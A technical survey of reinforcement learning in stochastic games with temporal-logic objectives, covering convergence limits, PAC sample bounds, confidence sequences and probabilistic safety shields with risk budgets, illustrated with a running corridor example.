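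### The guarantee holds only in the limit

The main objection to these theorems is that they require ε to be small enough and training to go on forever, without giving a threshold for ε or a safe stopping point.

If ε is too large, a learner can prefer the wrong strategy even after its estimates have fully converged. Suppose a robot must eventually charge forever, but under one strategy it loses contact with the charger once every 1,000 steps. This strategy fails with certainty because colour 2 keeps recurring. With ε = 0.01 and three colours, its expected total is about 0.91, so the learner prefers it to a strategy that succeeds with probability 0.9. With ε = 0.0001, the total falls to about 0.09. The right ε depends on how rarely bad events occur, which is unknown in advance.

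The lack of a stopping time is a deeper problem. Suppose the agent in the corridor game can again "creep" at s, but creeping now leads with a tiny probability p to G in one version of the game and to X in another. An agent that keeps creeping reaches G with probability 1 in the first version and crashes with probability 1 in the second. Going long reaches G with probability 0.9 in both.

If p is far below 1/n, an agent that has crept n times has probably never seen it lead anywhere, so it can't distinguish the two versions. To be within 0.05 of the best result in the first version, its final strategy must creep forever with probability at least 0.5. In the second version, any such strategy reaches G with probability at most 0.45. For any stopping time chosen in advance, some value of p is small enough to cause this failure. The same difficulty affects LTL objectives in general. *Reinforcement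 Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) notes that they are not PAC learnable.

This argument doesn't apply to a learner that knows a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, because after enough attempts without the rare outcome, the learner can conclude that the outcome is probably impossible. Finite-sample bounds for unknown games can use this kind of knowledge. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest that their method could also be extended to use it, but warn that learning could be arbitrarily slow if the smallest probability is tiny.

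The settings used in practice may not meet even the conditions for convergence in the limit. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) tested 15 combinations of reward schemes and learning algorithms using Mungojerrie. The experiments needed a version of the tool modified so that its learning rate shrank as Q-learning's convergence proof requires.

### Average rewards and memory

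Discounted rewards can't express all LTL requirements exactly, so another approach is to use the average reward per step over an infinite play instead. This does not work if the reward depends only on the current transition. The 2024 paper proves this with the example of a car that can stay at home or drive to a petrol station and back, and has to visit the station exactly once.

A car that makes one trip and then stays home forever has a long-run average reward equal to the reward for staying home, because a single trip does not affect an infinite average. A car that never leaves home has the same average but fails the requirement. Therefore, no choice of rewards can ensure that every strategy with the highest average meets the requirement, even when the designer knows every transition probability.

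The paper's solution is a reward machine, a reward function with finite memory. For the petrol station, the machine counts visits and gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the count is exactly one. For a general requirement in an unknown environment, it also records every transition that has occurred so far and uses this record to identify loops in which the agent could stay forever and meet the requirement. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows the prescribed actions in such a loop. If the agent deviates, the rewards stop until a new transition occurs. The machine may reward a bad loop if it has not yet recorded a transition that leads out of it. If the agent keeps going round the loop, that transition eventually occurs with probability 1, and the machine then stops rewarding the loop.

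Any strategy that maximises the average of these rewards also maximises the probability of meeting the requirement. To find one, the learner solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and looks for a strategy within 1/k of the best, failing with probability at most 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every successful round gives an optimal strategy.

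This removes the need to choose ε or a discount factor correctly in advance, but the learner can't tell when it has reached that round. The reward machine can also be exponentially large. The theorem covers only one-player problems with finitely many, fully observable states, so it does not establish the same result for two-player games. The impossibility results also apply to games, because a one-player problem is a game in which the opponent has no choices.

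### Several agents with their own requirements

A time limit makes learning easier because every run ends in success or failure. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a version of LTL for finite runs. Each agent has its own formula and a required probability of satisfying it. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium in which one agent meets its threshold, rather than protecting that agent against every possible opponent.

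Each agent has its own automaton, and the product also records the time. An agent whose formula sets a minimum probability gets a reward of 1 at the end of a successful run and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, its expected reward equals its probability of success, so there is no ε to choose. If runs can end early, discounting favours quick successes. A discount factor of about 0.99999 keeps the resulting error below 0.01 in runs of up to 1,000 steps.

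Adalat and colleagues prove that Nash-Q converges. At each state, Nash-Q computes an equilibrium of the one-shot game, whereas minimax-Q computes the game's zero-sum value. A one-shot game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and a small change in the estimates could make the algorithm switch between them. The proof therefore assumes that small errors in the estimates cause only small changes in the chosen equilibrium's payoffs. Nash-Q finished on only one of the eight test games, a repeated two-choice Stag Hunt, and ran out of time after 96 hours on the others. The other learning algorithms they tested were more practical but have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

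In a three-player pursuit game, one agent had to avoid collisions with probability at least 0.8. It succeeded in about 97 per cent of fresh test runs, with a confidence interval entirely above the threshold. In a harvesting game, an agent with the same threshold succeeded in about 82 per cent, but the interval extended down to 77 per cent, so the test was inconclusive. When agents in the harvesting game were trained further, one at a time, their improvements totalled about 0.21, which suggests that the original strategies were not close to an equilibrium.

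## Learning an unknown game within a stated error

The theorems about temporal-logic rewards guarantee a good strategy only after unlimited training, whereas a PAC guarantee also covers training that stops. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability p. Asadi and colleagues call a pair of learning algorithms, one for each player, PAC if there is a number N such that, with probability at least 1 − p, both stop within N steps with strategies that are within ε of optimal. N may depend on ε, p and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which are not given to the algorithms. For learning to count as tractable, N must also be polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/p.

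A strategy is within ε of optimal if its exploitability is at most ε. In the corridor game with ε = 0.05, a successful learner therefore finds a strategy that reaches G with probability at least 0.85 against every opponent, including those it never met in training.

### Sampling the corridor

Suppose the agent knows everything about the corridor game except the crash probability after "block", which it estimates from n independent tries. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, the estimate is off by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). Keeping this bound to 5 per cent with ε = 0.05 takes 738 tries. Halving ε raises the number to 2,952, while keeping ε at 0.05 and raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent raises it to 1,521.

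If about 148 of the 738 tries end in a crash, the agent can be 95 per cent confident that the crash probability is between 0.15 and 0.25. It knows that "block" sends it back to s with probability 0.5, so half of all blocked visits end the game. Against an opponent who always blocks, always-short is therefore twice as likely to crash as a single try, and its worst-case probability of reaching G is between 0.5 and 0.7. Although wide, this range lies entirely below the 0.9 for always-long, so the agent can already choose correctly.

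If the return probability is also unknown, the agent has to estimate the probabilities of reaching G and of crashing separately. With 877 tries, it can estimate both to within 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, and the range for always-short is again 0.5 to 0.7.

Longer games need more tries because small errors add up. If "block" sent the agent back with probability 0.99, an error in the crash probability would be multiplied by 100 instead of 2, and the agent would need about 1.8 million tries for the same final precision.

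### Why a target without a deadline is hard to learn

The "creep" example showed that no stopping time fixed in advance is safe for every game. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 otherwise, and any finite run of tails is consistent with both. Unlimited time is therefore enough to cause the problem, even without an opponent or a decision to make.

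A deadline removes the need to distinguish a very small probability from zero. If heads has to come up within 1,000 tosses, a coin with a one-in-a-million chance of heads succeeds with probability about 0.001, so mistaking it for a coin without heads causes little error. Discounting has a similar effect. Safety objectives without a deadline are as hard to learn as reachability, because an action that has caused no crash in N tries may still have a small chance of causing one, and a crash is then certain if the agent repeats the action forever.

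### An opponent who withholds its moves

A hostile opponent can also stop the agent from learning by avoiding the moves that the agent needs to see. In an example from Asadi and colleagues, the opponent has an extra action at the start that takes the play straight to the agent's target. A sensible opponent would never use this action in a real game, but a hostile one can use it in every training run. The agent then wins each run in one step and learns nothing about the rest of the game. Losing these runs doesn't hurt the opponent, since a PAC guarantee applies only to the final strategies.

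In the corridor, an opponent who always waits can prevent the agent from being sure of learning a strategy within 0.05 of the game's value. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether "block" works as usual or has exactly the same effects as "wait". If blocking works as usual, each trip into a blocked corridor lowers the agent's chance of reaching G by 0.15, so a strategy within 0.05 of the value can go short on its first move with probability at most 1/3. If blocking is harmless, always-short reaches G with certainty and the value is 1. Ever going long then lowers the agent's chance by 0.1, so a strategy within 0.05 of the value must go short on its first move with probability at least 1/2. No strategy meets both conditions, and the agent can't learn which case it is in because training against this opponent looks the same in both.

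The agent could still treat the unseen move as a certain crash and go long. This guarantees 0.9 in both cases, although the agent can't tell whether it is giving up 0.1. A hostile training opponent therefore rules out a promise of near-optimal play, but not every safety guarantee. The value an agent can guarantee by assuming the worst depends on what it has seen, which is almost nothing in Asadi and colleagues' example.

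Recorded games can also lack information the learner needs, even if nobody is hiding anything. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) describe a three-state game in which the opponent chooses between a harmless state and a contest that a skilled agent wins on average. Expert opponents avoid the contest, so recordings of expert play never show how to handle it. An opponent can then exploit an agent that learned from these recordings by entering the contest. Freihaut and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such recordings can avoid this. A learner that can ask the expert what to do in the states the learner itself visits can learn a near-equilibrium with a number of questions that grows as 1/ε².

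An arbitrary opponent is less of an obstacle if the agent only has to earn nearly the game's value on average while it learns. Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, study an agent that keeps a probability distribution over possible games. Before each run, it draws one game from this distribution and plays an equilibrium strategy for it. Over K runs of H steps, its expected total shortfall from the equilibrium value is at most

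37HS√(ABKH log(SABKH))

whatever the opponent does, where S is the number of states and A and B are the numbers of actions. The expectation also averages over the agent's initial beliefs about the game. The shortfall per run tends to zero as K grows.

This result doesn't contradict the impossibility argument. The agent can win if the opponent in the corridor always waits, and it learns what blocking does once the opponent starts to block. The opponent therefore can't benefit from blocking without revealing its effect. The agent's current strategy may still be highly exploitable, so a developer can't use the result to decide when to stop training and deploy the agent.

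### What the learner can know in advance

An opponent may never play some moves, which prevents the learner from observing their effects. Most PAC results for games avoid this problem by letting one learner control both players during training, or by having both players follow prescribed algorithms. These results still require some extra knowledge when the goal is to reach a target with no deadline.

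One option is to tell the learner the game's graph, meaning which transitions are possible. This settles the coin problem, because if heads is possible, it will eventually come up. But knowing the graph doesn't give an advance limit on how many samples the learner needs. Suppose that, for some tiny q, "creep" leads to G with probability 2q and to X with probability q, or the other way round. An agent that keeps creeping reaches G with probability 2/3 in one case and 1/3 in the other, and it needs about 1/(3q) tries to see an informative outcome. An algorithm can still measure its remaining error as it runs and stop once that is small enough.

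The learner can instead use the lower limit on non-zero transition probabilities mentioned earlier to work out the graph from data. If the limit is 0.01, the learner can rule out an outcome that hasn't occurred in 299 tries with 95 per cent confidence. The limit also bounds the expected time to reach a target, but Asadi and colleagues' general bound is exponential in the number of states. For the corridor, which has four states and a smallest probability of 0.1, the bound is 10,000 steps.

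Asadi and colleagues instead assume an upper bound on the expected conditional distance, a measure of how long success takes. For a fixed opponent strategy, the agent's fastest best reply is the one that reaches the target soonest on average, counting only the plays that reach it. The expected conditional distance is the largest of these average times over all opponent strategies. In the corridor it is below 5 steps, since a visit to s takes at most two steps and at least half of all trips into the corridor end the game.

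If this distance is at most L, the learner can impose a deadline. At most a fraction ε of the successful plays can take longer than L/ε steps, because otherwise the average would exceed L. Asadi and colleagues use a deadline of 2(L + 1)/ε steps, which changes the value by at most ε/2. With L = 5 and ε = 0.1, the deadline is 120 steps.

The definition covers all opponent strategies because a deadline can also cause the opponent's learner to choose the wrong strategy. In Asadi and colleagues' example, the agent can take a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.9 or hand the move to the opponent. The opponent can then offer a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.8, or it can stall. Each stalling step has a 0.001 chance of leading to the target and otherwise changes nothing. Without a deadline, an opponent that keeps stalling eventually loses with certainty, so it should offer the gamble.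 With a deadline of 100 steps, stalling keeps the agent's chance of success below 0.1, so a learner would choose to stall.

The correct distance in this game is 1,001, because the agent's best reply to stalling is to wait it out. Several simpler definitions of the distance give 1 or 2, because they let the agent take the quick gamble or the opponent avoid stalling, so a deadline based on them would be far too short. The user still has to supply a limit on this distance for a game whose probabilities are unknown, and Asadi and colleagues leave estimating it to future work.

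### Bounds from sampled plays

In 2016, Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu published PAC algorithms for turn-based games with temporal-logic requirements. According to Asadi and colleagues, the algorithms combine satisfying a requirement almost surely with optimising a numerical payoff. This avoids the hardest part of the problem, because whether an agent can satisfy a requirement almost surely in a finite game depends only on which transitions are possible. Small errors in the probabilities therefore affect only the payoff.

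In 2019, Pranav Ashok, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger gave a method for estimating the probability of reaching a target, given either the game's graph or a minimum transition probability. The method samples plays, computes an interval for each transition probability, and then bounds the value from below and above, much as value iteration does for a known game. It repeats these steps until the bounds are close enough.

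Suppose sampling in the corridor has shown that "long" crashes with probability 0.05 to 0.15, and that "block" leads to G with probability 0.25 to 0.35 and back to s with probability 0.5. The value at s is 0.85 under the least favourable probabilities and 0.95 under the most favourable. A user who needs the value within 0.05 can stop sampling and report 0.9.

The method gives no advance bound on how many samples it needs. It also needs a single learner that controls both players and sees every state and action. Asadi and colleagues remove both limitations.

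### Learning without sharing information

In Asadi and colleagues' setting, each player runs its own algorithm and sees only the states in which it moves. It also learns whose turn it is and when the play has reached the target, but not what the other player did. Neither player can build a model of the game from this information, so the algorithms directly learn which actions to take.

Each algorithm keeps a separate entry for every combination of state and step up to the deadline, and works backwards from the last step. For each entry, the player tries its actions while the strategy for later steps stays fixed, and keeps the action that seems to win most often. In the corridor, the opponent's algorithm compares how often the agent fails after "block" and after "wait", without having to estimate the probability, 0.3, that blocking leads to G.

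The players reuse strategies from earlier rounds to reach an entry. Entries that a player has rarely visited count as extra targets for that player, which encourages it to explore. Training stops when a round adds no well-explored entries for either player. Half of the permitted error ε allows for slightly wrong choices of action, and half for entries the strategies seldom reach.

With a deadline of H steps, S states and A actions, learning takes at most on the order of H⁷S³A/ε³ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without a deadline but with an expected conditional distance of at most L, the bound is on the order of L⁷S³A/ε¹⁰. Asadi and colleagues describe this as the first explicit polynomial bound for such games. For the corridor with L = 5 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 10¹⁷ steps before constants and logarithms.

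Private learning still requires both players to run the prescribed algorithms during training, and an opponent that refuses can withhold its moves. The learned strategies are near-optimal against any later opponent.

### Simultaneous moves and missing equilibria

*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) studies two players who move at the same time and whose interests may partly coincide. Its algorithm, PAC-CSG, looks for a memoryless Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Like other equilibria, such an equilibrium gives a worst-case guarantee only for zero-sum objectives.

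PAC-CSG knows the game's graph and rewards, and it controls both players in training. For each state and pair of actions, it keeps a confidence set of plausible transition probabilities. After n samples, the set contains every distribution whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

√((2/n) ln((2^S − 2)/δ))

where S is the number of states and δ is the permitted chance of error. With 738 samples of "block" and δ = 0.05, this radius is about 0.124, which means that the estimate misplaces at most 0.062 of the probability. PAC-CSG needs all its sets to be correct at every sample count, so it has to divide δ among them. In the corridor, this roughly doubles the radius.

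To decide what to explore, PAC-CSG treats the two players as a team whose only aim is to reach an action pair with too few samples. It chooses the plan that does best under the least favourable probabilities in the confidence sets, because a plan that relies on favourable transitions may never reach such a pair. He and Parker assume that the players can reach every relevant pair with probability at least p_reach, whatever the transition probabilities on the known graph. This is a strong condition, because a possible transition could be arbitrarily rare. Their software assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.00001.

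Errors in the transition probabilities accumulate during a play. If every radius is at most d, the predicted distribution over states is off by at most hd after h steps. With rewards of at most R per step, the predicted total over H steps is then off by at most about RH²d/2. PAC-CSG stops sampling when this is at most ε/4. The number of plays it needs is at most of the order of

R²H⁴S²A/(p_reach ε²)

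ignoring logarithmic factors, where A is the number of action pairs.

The algorithm then looks for a strategy for each player such that, in every game the confidence sets allow, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. If it finds such strategies, they are an approximate equilibrium of the true game. If it finds none, it reports that the true game has no exact memoryless equilibrium.

If the algorithm reports that no strategies pass the test, the true game has no exact equilibrium, with the chosen confidence (95 per cent in the experiments). In an exact equilibrium, nobody can gain by deviating. Moving from the true game to another game in the confidence sets changes each payoff by at most ε/2, so it changes the gain from a deviation by at most ε. Any exact equilibrium would therefore pass the test. This argument requires a solver that always finds suitable strategies if they exist. The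 converse is false, because a game without an exact equilibrium can still have approximate ones that pass.

He and Parker tested PAC-CSG ten times on each objective in six small games, mostly with ε = 0.1.

| Game | Main difficulty | Plays sampled, in millions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic Preferences | One objective has no exact equilibrium | 79–83 | Certificate in all ten runs for that objective |
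| Delayed Coordination | Players must cooperate in three successive states | 43–184 | Same value as the exact solver |
| Hide-or-run | Without a deadline, no strategy attains the value | 13–32 | Near-optimal strategy, no certificate |
| Mixed NE | Players must randomise | 43 | Same value as the exact solver |
| Safe vs. Risky | Some actions are more sensitive to errors in the probabilities | 25–59 | Same value as the exact solver |
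| Traffic Merge | Safety depends on several coordinated moves | 31–244 | Same value as the exact solver |

In hide-or-run, the snowball game from earlier, PAC-CSG returned a strategy that hides with probability 0.999 in each round. This is a good approximate solution, so a certificate was unnecessary even though no exact optimal strategy exists.

In a separate comparison, random exploration needed 17 times as many plays as PAC-CSG's own exploration on Delayed Coordination. Most of the training time in that game went to one hard-to-reach action pair. The learned strategy was worthless for the first third of training, then earned half the best total payoff, and became fully cooperative only shortly before the end. The stopping rule is conservative because it depends on the least certain pair, but in this run stopping much earlier would have given a worse strategy.

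### Self-play with a fixed number of steps

In zero-sum games with a fixed number of steps, the learner doesn't need to know the game's graph or a lower bound on its transition probabilities. Rare transitions have few steps in which to affect the outcome, and self-play lets the algorithm choose moves for both sides. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare the known rates for such games. They measure error as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best reply. This equals the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, so if the error is at most ε, each player's exploitability is also at most ε.

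V-learning doesn't keep an estimate for every pair of actions, so the number of samples it needs grows with A + B, where A and B are the players' numbers of actions. The strategies it produces depend on more than the current state and step, so they aren't Markov. Nash-VI estimates the transition probabilities and produces Markov strategies, but the number of samples it needs grows with AB. Li and colleagues' algorithm, ME-Nash-QL, has the same rate as Nash-VI without storing a model. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each action pair, with a bonus for pairs it has rarely tried.

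The following table applies these bounds, without constants and logarithmic factors, to a game with four states, two actions per player and 20 steps, with ε = 0.1. The probability that a play of the corridor game is unfinished after 20 steps is at most about 0.001.

| Method | Bound | Size for this game |
|---|---|---|
| V-learning | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² | 1.0 × 10^11 steps |
| Nash-VI | H⁴SAB/ε² | 2.6 × 10^8 steps |
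| ME-Nash-QL | H⁴SAB/ε² | 2.6 × 10^8 steps, after a minimum of 1.6 × 10^14 |
| PAC-CSG, with p_reach = 1 | H⁴S²AB/ε² | 1.0 × 10^9 plays |
| Asadi and colleagues' private learning | H⁷S³A/ε³ | 1.6 × 10^14 steps |

The minimum for ME-Nash-QL comes from its burn-in, the number of samples it needs before its rate applies. This is on the order of SABH¹⁰, compared with S³ABH⁴ for Nash-VI, so ME-Nash-QL has the lower burn-in only if the number of states exceeds H³, which is 8,000 here. For a game as small as the corridor, Nash-VI has the better guarantee.

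Better algorithms can't avoid most of this sampling. Li and colleagues note that a lower bound for single-player problems has the order H⁴SA/ε². The best rates for games are larger by a factor of at most B. V-learning avoids the product of the action counts, but its rate has an extra factor of H².

### Whether bounds of this size are usable

By a hand calculation, fewer than 1,000 samples of "block" were enough to choose the right route in the corridor. The general bounds are at least several hundred thousand times larger, partly because they also cover games that give a reward at every step and games in which every estimate affects the choice of strategy. The omitted constants can make them even larger. For 20 steps and ε = 0.1, PAC-CSG's stopping rule would require about 7 billion samples of each action pair. Yueh and colleagues' bound on the average shortfall falls below 0.1 only after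 about 2.4 trillion runs.

Bounds like these are still useful for comparing algorithms and predicting how the number of plays grows. In He and Parker's experiments, it grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 3.9 and as 1/ε to the power 2.1, close to the theoretical exponents of 4 and 2. The exponent for the number of states was 1.4, below the theoretical 2.

PAC-CSG is practical for very small games with a fast simulator. Its largest test took about five hours per run on a desktop-class chip and used less than half a gigabyte of memory. A physical robot that needs ten seconds per play would take about 77 years to complete the 244 million plays of the largest Traffic Merge test. Learning in a simulator avoids this delay, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator's transition probabilities, so the developer needs separate evidence that they match the real ones.

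### Confidence sequences

Algorithms that check their results repeatedly and stop when the error looks small cannot rely on ordinary 95 per cent intervals, which are valid for a number of samples fixed in advance. If the agent checks after 100 tries and again after 200, it has two chances to be wrong. With unlimited checking, the usual intervals will almost surely exclude the true probability at some point, provided the permitted error is small enough. Kueffner and colleagues report that most published methods of this kind for single-player problems do not correct for this, which invalidates their proofs.

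Ashok and colleagues' 2019 method is an exception. It divides the permitted error between rounds, halving the share each time, so the total stays within the limit. But the original software had a bug in this step, and the halving makes later intervals wider than necessary.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated confidence, however long sampling continues. One way to build it is to bet against each possible value of the unknown probability. To test whether "block" crashes with probability 0.3, a gambler starts with 1 unit and multiplies it by 2/3 after every crash and by 8/7 after every other outcome. If 0.3 is correct, the expected multiplier is 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 8/7 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain.

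The gambler's wealth is then a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present value. Jean Ville proved that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 has at most a 1/20 probability of ever reaching 20. The learner can therefore reject 0.3 as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting it if it is the true value. If the true crash probability is 0.2 and the gambler bets on that value, this takes roughly 116 tries. A real learner doesn't know the true value, so it bets on its running estimate and typically needs somewhat longer. The values it hasn't rejected form the current interval.

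Kueffner and colleagues also apply this idea to the expected value of the next state, which value iteration uses, and so avoid the loss from bounding each transition probability separately. They compared 20 methods on single-player benchmarks. On average, this method needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each problem, while their corrected version of the 2019 method needed 50 times as many. The best version of the older round-by-round approach needed 5.9 times as many, so much of the improvement over the 2019 method comes from dividing the permitted error more sensibly and using tighter standard intervals.

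The intervals should work equally well in games, because they describe transitions and don't depend on which player chose the action. PAC-CSG's confidence sets are already valid at every sample count, but they shrink more slowly than the best confidence sequences. Using those sequences instead would reduce a logarithmic factor but not the H⁴ factor.

Tighter intervals help most when crashes are rare. After 738 tries without a crash, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 5 per cent on the crash probability. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of crashes, gives 0.5 per cent. Both figures assume that the number of tries was fixed in advance. A confidence sequence based on the same distribution lets the learner stop at any time and keeps much of the Clopper-Pearson interval's advantage.

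The learner has to visit dangerous states to measure them, even with the most efficient statistics. Kueffner and colleagues have the agent explore unsafe states deliberately, and they distinguish this setting from one where it must stay safe while learning. The corridor agent crashed about 148 times while collecting its 738 samples of "block", and building a shield from a learned model requires the same kind of data.

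## Shields that block unsafe actions

The corridor agent crashed about 148 times while measuring how dangerous "block" is. A developer who already has a model of the dangers can prevent most of these crashes with a shield, a program that stops the agent's unsafe actions before they reach the environment. The agent can then use any learning algorithm, including a neural network that nobody can verify, because the safety argument depends only on the shield and its model.

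### Building the table

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), describes the construction. The developer first writes a safety model, a game that includes only the features that matter for safety. For a delivery drone, these include its position and the wind, but not the temperature or the parcel's destination. The developer then states the requirement, such as never hitting a building. If the requirement depends on the history of the play, an automaton can track that history, so the requirement can always be expressed as avoiding certain states.

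An algorithm then solves the game and finds the winning region. For each state in this region, it builds a table of every action that keeps the play inside the region whatever the opponent does. The shield only has to look up the current state in this table. For example, if the corridor agent can "stay" at s and must never crash, the table's only entry for s is "stay".

Leaving out features that don't affect safety can shrink the model enormously. In the arcade game Pac-Man, the pellets affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player. Each pellet is either present or eaten, so 40 pellets multiply the number of states by about a trillion. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) built safety models for Pac-Man and for warehouse robots that were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models.

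### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) provides software for both. Shielding before the choice requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list, whereas shielding afterwards works with any algorithm but can distort what the agent learns.

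Suppose the agent picks "short", the shield substitutes "long", and the agent reaches G. If the learner credits the reward to "short", it will value that action at 0.9 without having tried it. Könighofer and her colleagues recommend crediting the action the agent actually carried out. The developer also has to choose the replacement, which can be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the permitted action with the highest Q-value.

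With either type of shield, safety holds from the first step of training. The play starts in the winning region, and every permitted action keeps it there no matter how the opponent replies. This is true however the agent picks among the permitted actions, so an untrained agent exploring at random is as safe as a fully trained one. Learning algorithms also keep their convergence guarantees if the shield doesn't change over time, because the shield and the environment together form an ordinary environment with fewer actions.

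The shield has to stay on after training. An agent that has never tried the blocked actions may have learned nothing about their dangers, and may choose them once the shield is removed.

### Why a limit on each action is not enough

Sometimes no useful action is completely safe, so the developer has to accept some risk. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of a crash if the agent takes that action now and plays as safely as possible afterwards:

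risk(x, i) = Σ P(y | x, i) ρ(y)

Here ρ(y) is the lowest crash probability the agent can guarantee from state y against every opponent, and ρ(y) = 1 if y is a crash state. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a set threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones.

In the original corridor game, "long" has a risk of 0.1. "Short" leads to a, where the opponent can block. If it does, the agent crashes with probability 0.2 and returns to s with probability 0.5, where the safest action has a risk of 0.1. The risk of "short" is therefore 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

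| Action at s | Risk | Crash probability if the agent always chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Short | 0.25 | 0.4 |

A threshold of 0.25 permits both actions, yet an agent that always goes short crashes with probability 0.4. The risk computed for "short" assumes that the agent will go long after returning to s, but the shield doesn't enforce this. The same failure occurs for any threshold of at least 0.25 but below 0.4.

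Könighofer and her co-workers acknowledge this problem and give an example. In each of four consecutive states, the agent can take a safe action or one that has a 0.1 chance of disaster. A threshold of 0.1 permits the risky action every time, and an agent that always takes it has a 0.34 chance of disaster overall. With 50 such states, the chance would be above 0.99.

They still prefer this kind of shield. The alternative can be hard to compute, and they consider it too conservative because it restricts an agent for risks it has already survived. The charge of conservatism is fair if the limit applies to each decision separately, since past luck is then irrelevant. But if the limit applies to a whole delivery run, as a threshold guarantee does, the shield has to take earlier risks into account.

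The problem does not arise when the threshold is zero and some action is permitted at the start, because an action with no risk can lead only to states from which the agent can continue without risk.

In 2018, Jansen and colleagues built a shield with a relative limit, which compares each action's risk with the lowest risk available in that state. This does not solve the problem either. In the corridor, the lowest risk is 40 per cent of the risk of "short", so a shield that accepts this ratio still permits "short" on every visit. If some action has no risk, the relative limit blocks every action that has any risk, however small.

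### A risk budget carried in the state

The repair is to give the agent a risk budget for the whole run and make the remaining budget part of the state. When the agent moves, it also assigns a budget to each state that might come next. The shield enforces two rules:

- Whatever the opponent does, the average of the next budgets, weighted by their probabilities, is at most the current budget. A crash counts as 1.
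- Each next budget is at least the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from that state.

Suppose the corridor agent starts at s with a budget of 0.25, goes short, and reaches a with the same budget. If the opponent blocks, the agent crashes with probability 0.2 and returns to s with probability 0.5. Its budget on returning to s, q, must satisfy 0.2 + 0.5q ≤ 0.25, so q is at most 0.1. Going short again has a risk of 0.25, which exceeds this budget, so the agent has to go long. Its total crash probability is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, exactly the limit.

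If the opponent waits instead, no crash can occur on that visit, and the first rule would allow a budget of up to 0.625 when the agent returns to s. A shield that observes the opponent's action could therefore let the agent go short again. A shield that observes only the agent's return to s must account for a possible block and set the budget to 0.1.

The budget limits the crash probability. The first rule prevents the expected budget from rising, so the budget is a supermartingale and its expected value is at most 0.25 after any number of steps. The budget is 1 on every play that has crashed and at least 0 on every other play, so the probability of a crash is at most 0.25. The second rule ensures that the agent always has a permitted action.

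Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a guarantee for problems with a single decision-maker. The agent may randomise, and the shield limits the average risk of its mix of actions. They also show that, if the lowest risks are exact, the best strategy under the shield achieves as much reward as the best strategy that meets the limit. In practice, the algorithm computes upper bounds on the lowest risks, because an estimate that is too low would break the guarantee.

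In every test with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, the shield kept the agent within its risk limit throughout training. The tests included a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states in the safety model. The shielded agent also earned more reward than agents trained with Constrained Policy Optimization or a version of PPO that penalizes unsafe behaviour. However, in a task where the direct route led through lava, it learned much more slowly than ordinary PPO because it had to find a safe way round.

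*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a budget without a model. It trains a neural network, called a critic, to estimate the lowest expected future cost of each action. The resulting bound on the agent's expected discounted cost depends on the critic's error. This guarantee is weaker than one computed from a known model, because a developer must first bound the critic's error to get a definite number.

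### Why the agent has to declare its plans

In these methods, the agent has to assign its future budgets before it knows which state comes next. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains why these budgets matter. It proves that no shield that observes only the choices made in the current run can both make every strategy safe and leave every safe strategy unchanged, if the permitted crash probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

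Their example amounts to a fork where chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can take a safe action or one that certainly leads to a crash. If the probability of a crash may be at most 0.5, a strategy is still safe if it takes the fatal action on one side, but not on both. A shield that blocks the fatal action on the left therefore interferes with a safe strategy that takes it only there. A shield that permits it on the left must block it on the right, and so interferes with a safe strategy that takes it only on the right.

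A budget avoids the dilemma because the agent must divide 0.5 between the two sides in advance. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, and the shield can permit either plan.

Heck and colleagues instead build shields for agents that declare nothing. Their shield first permits only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's past choices and permits each one if even the worst strategy allowed by the enlarged shield would still meet the limit. The order of the log matters because permitting the fatal action on the left rules it out on the right.

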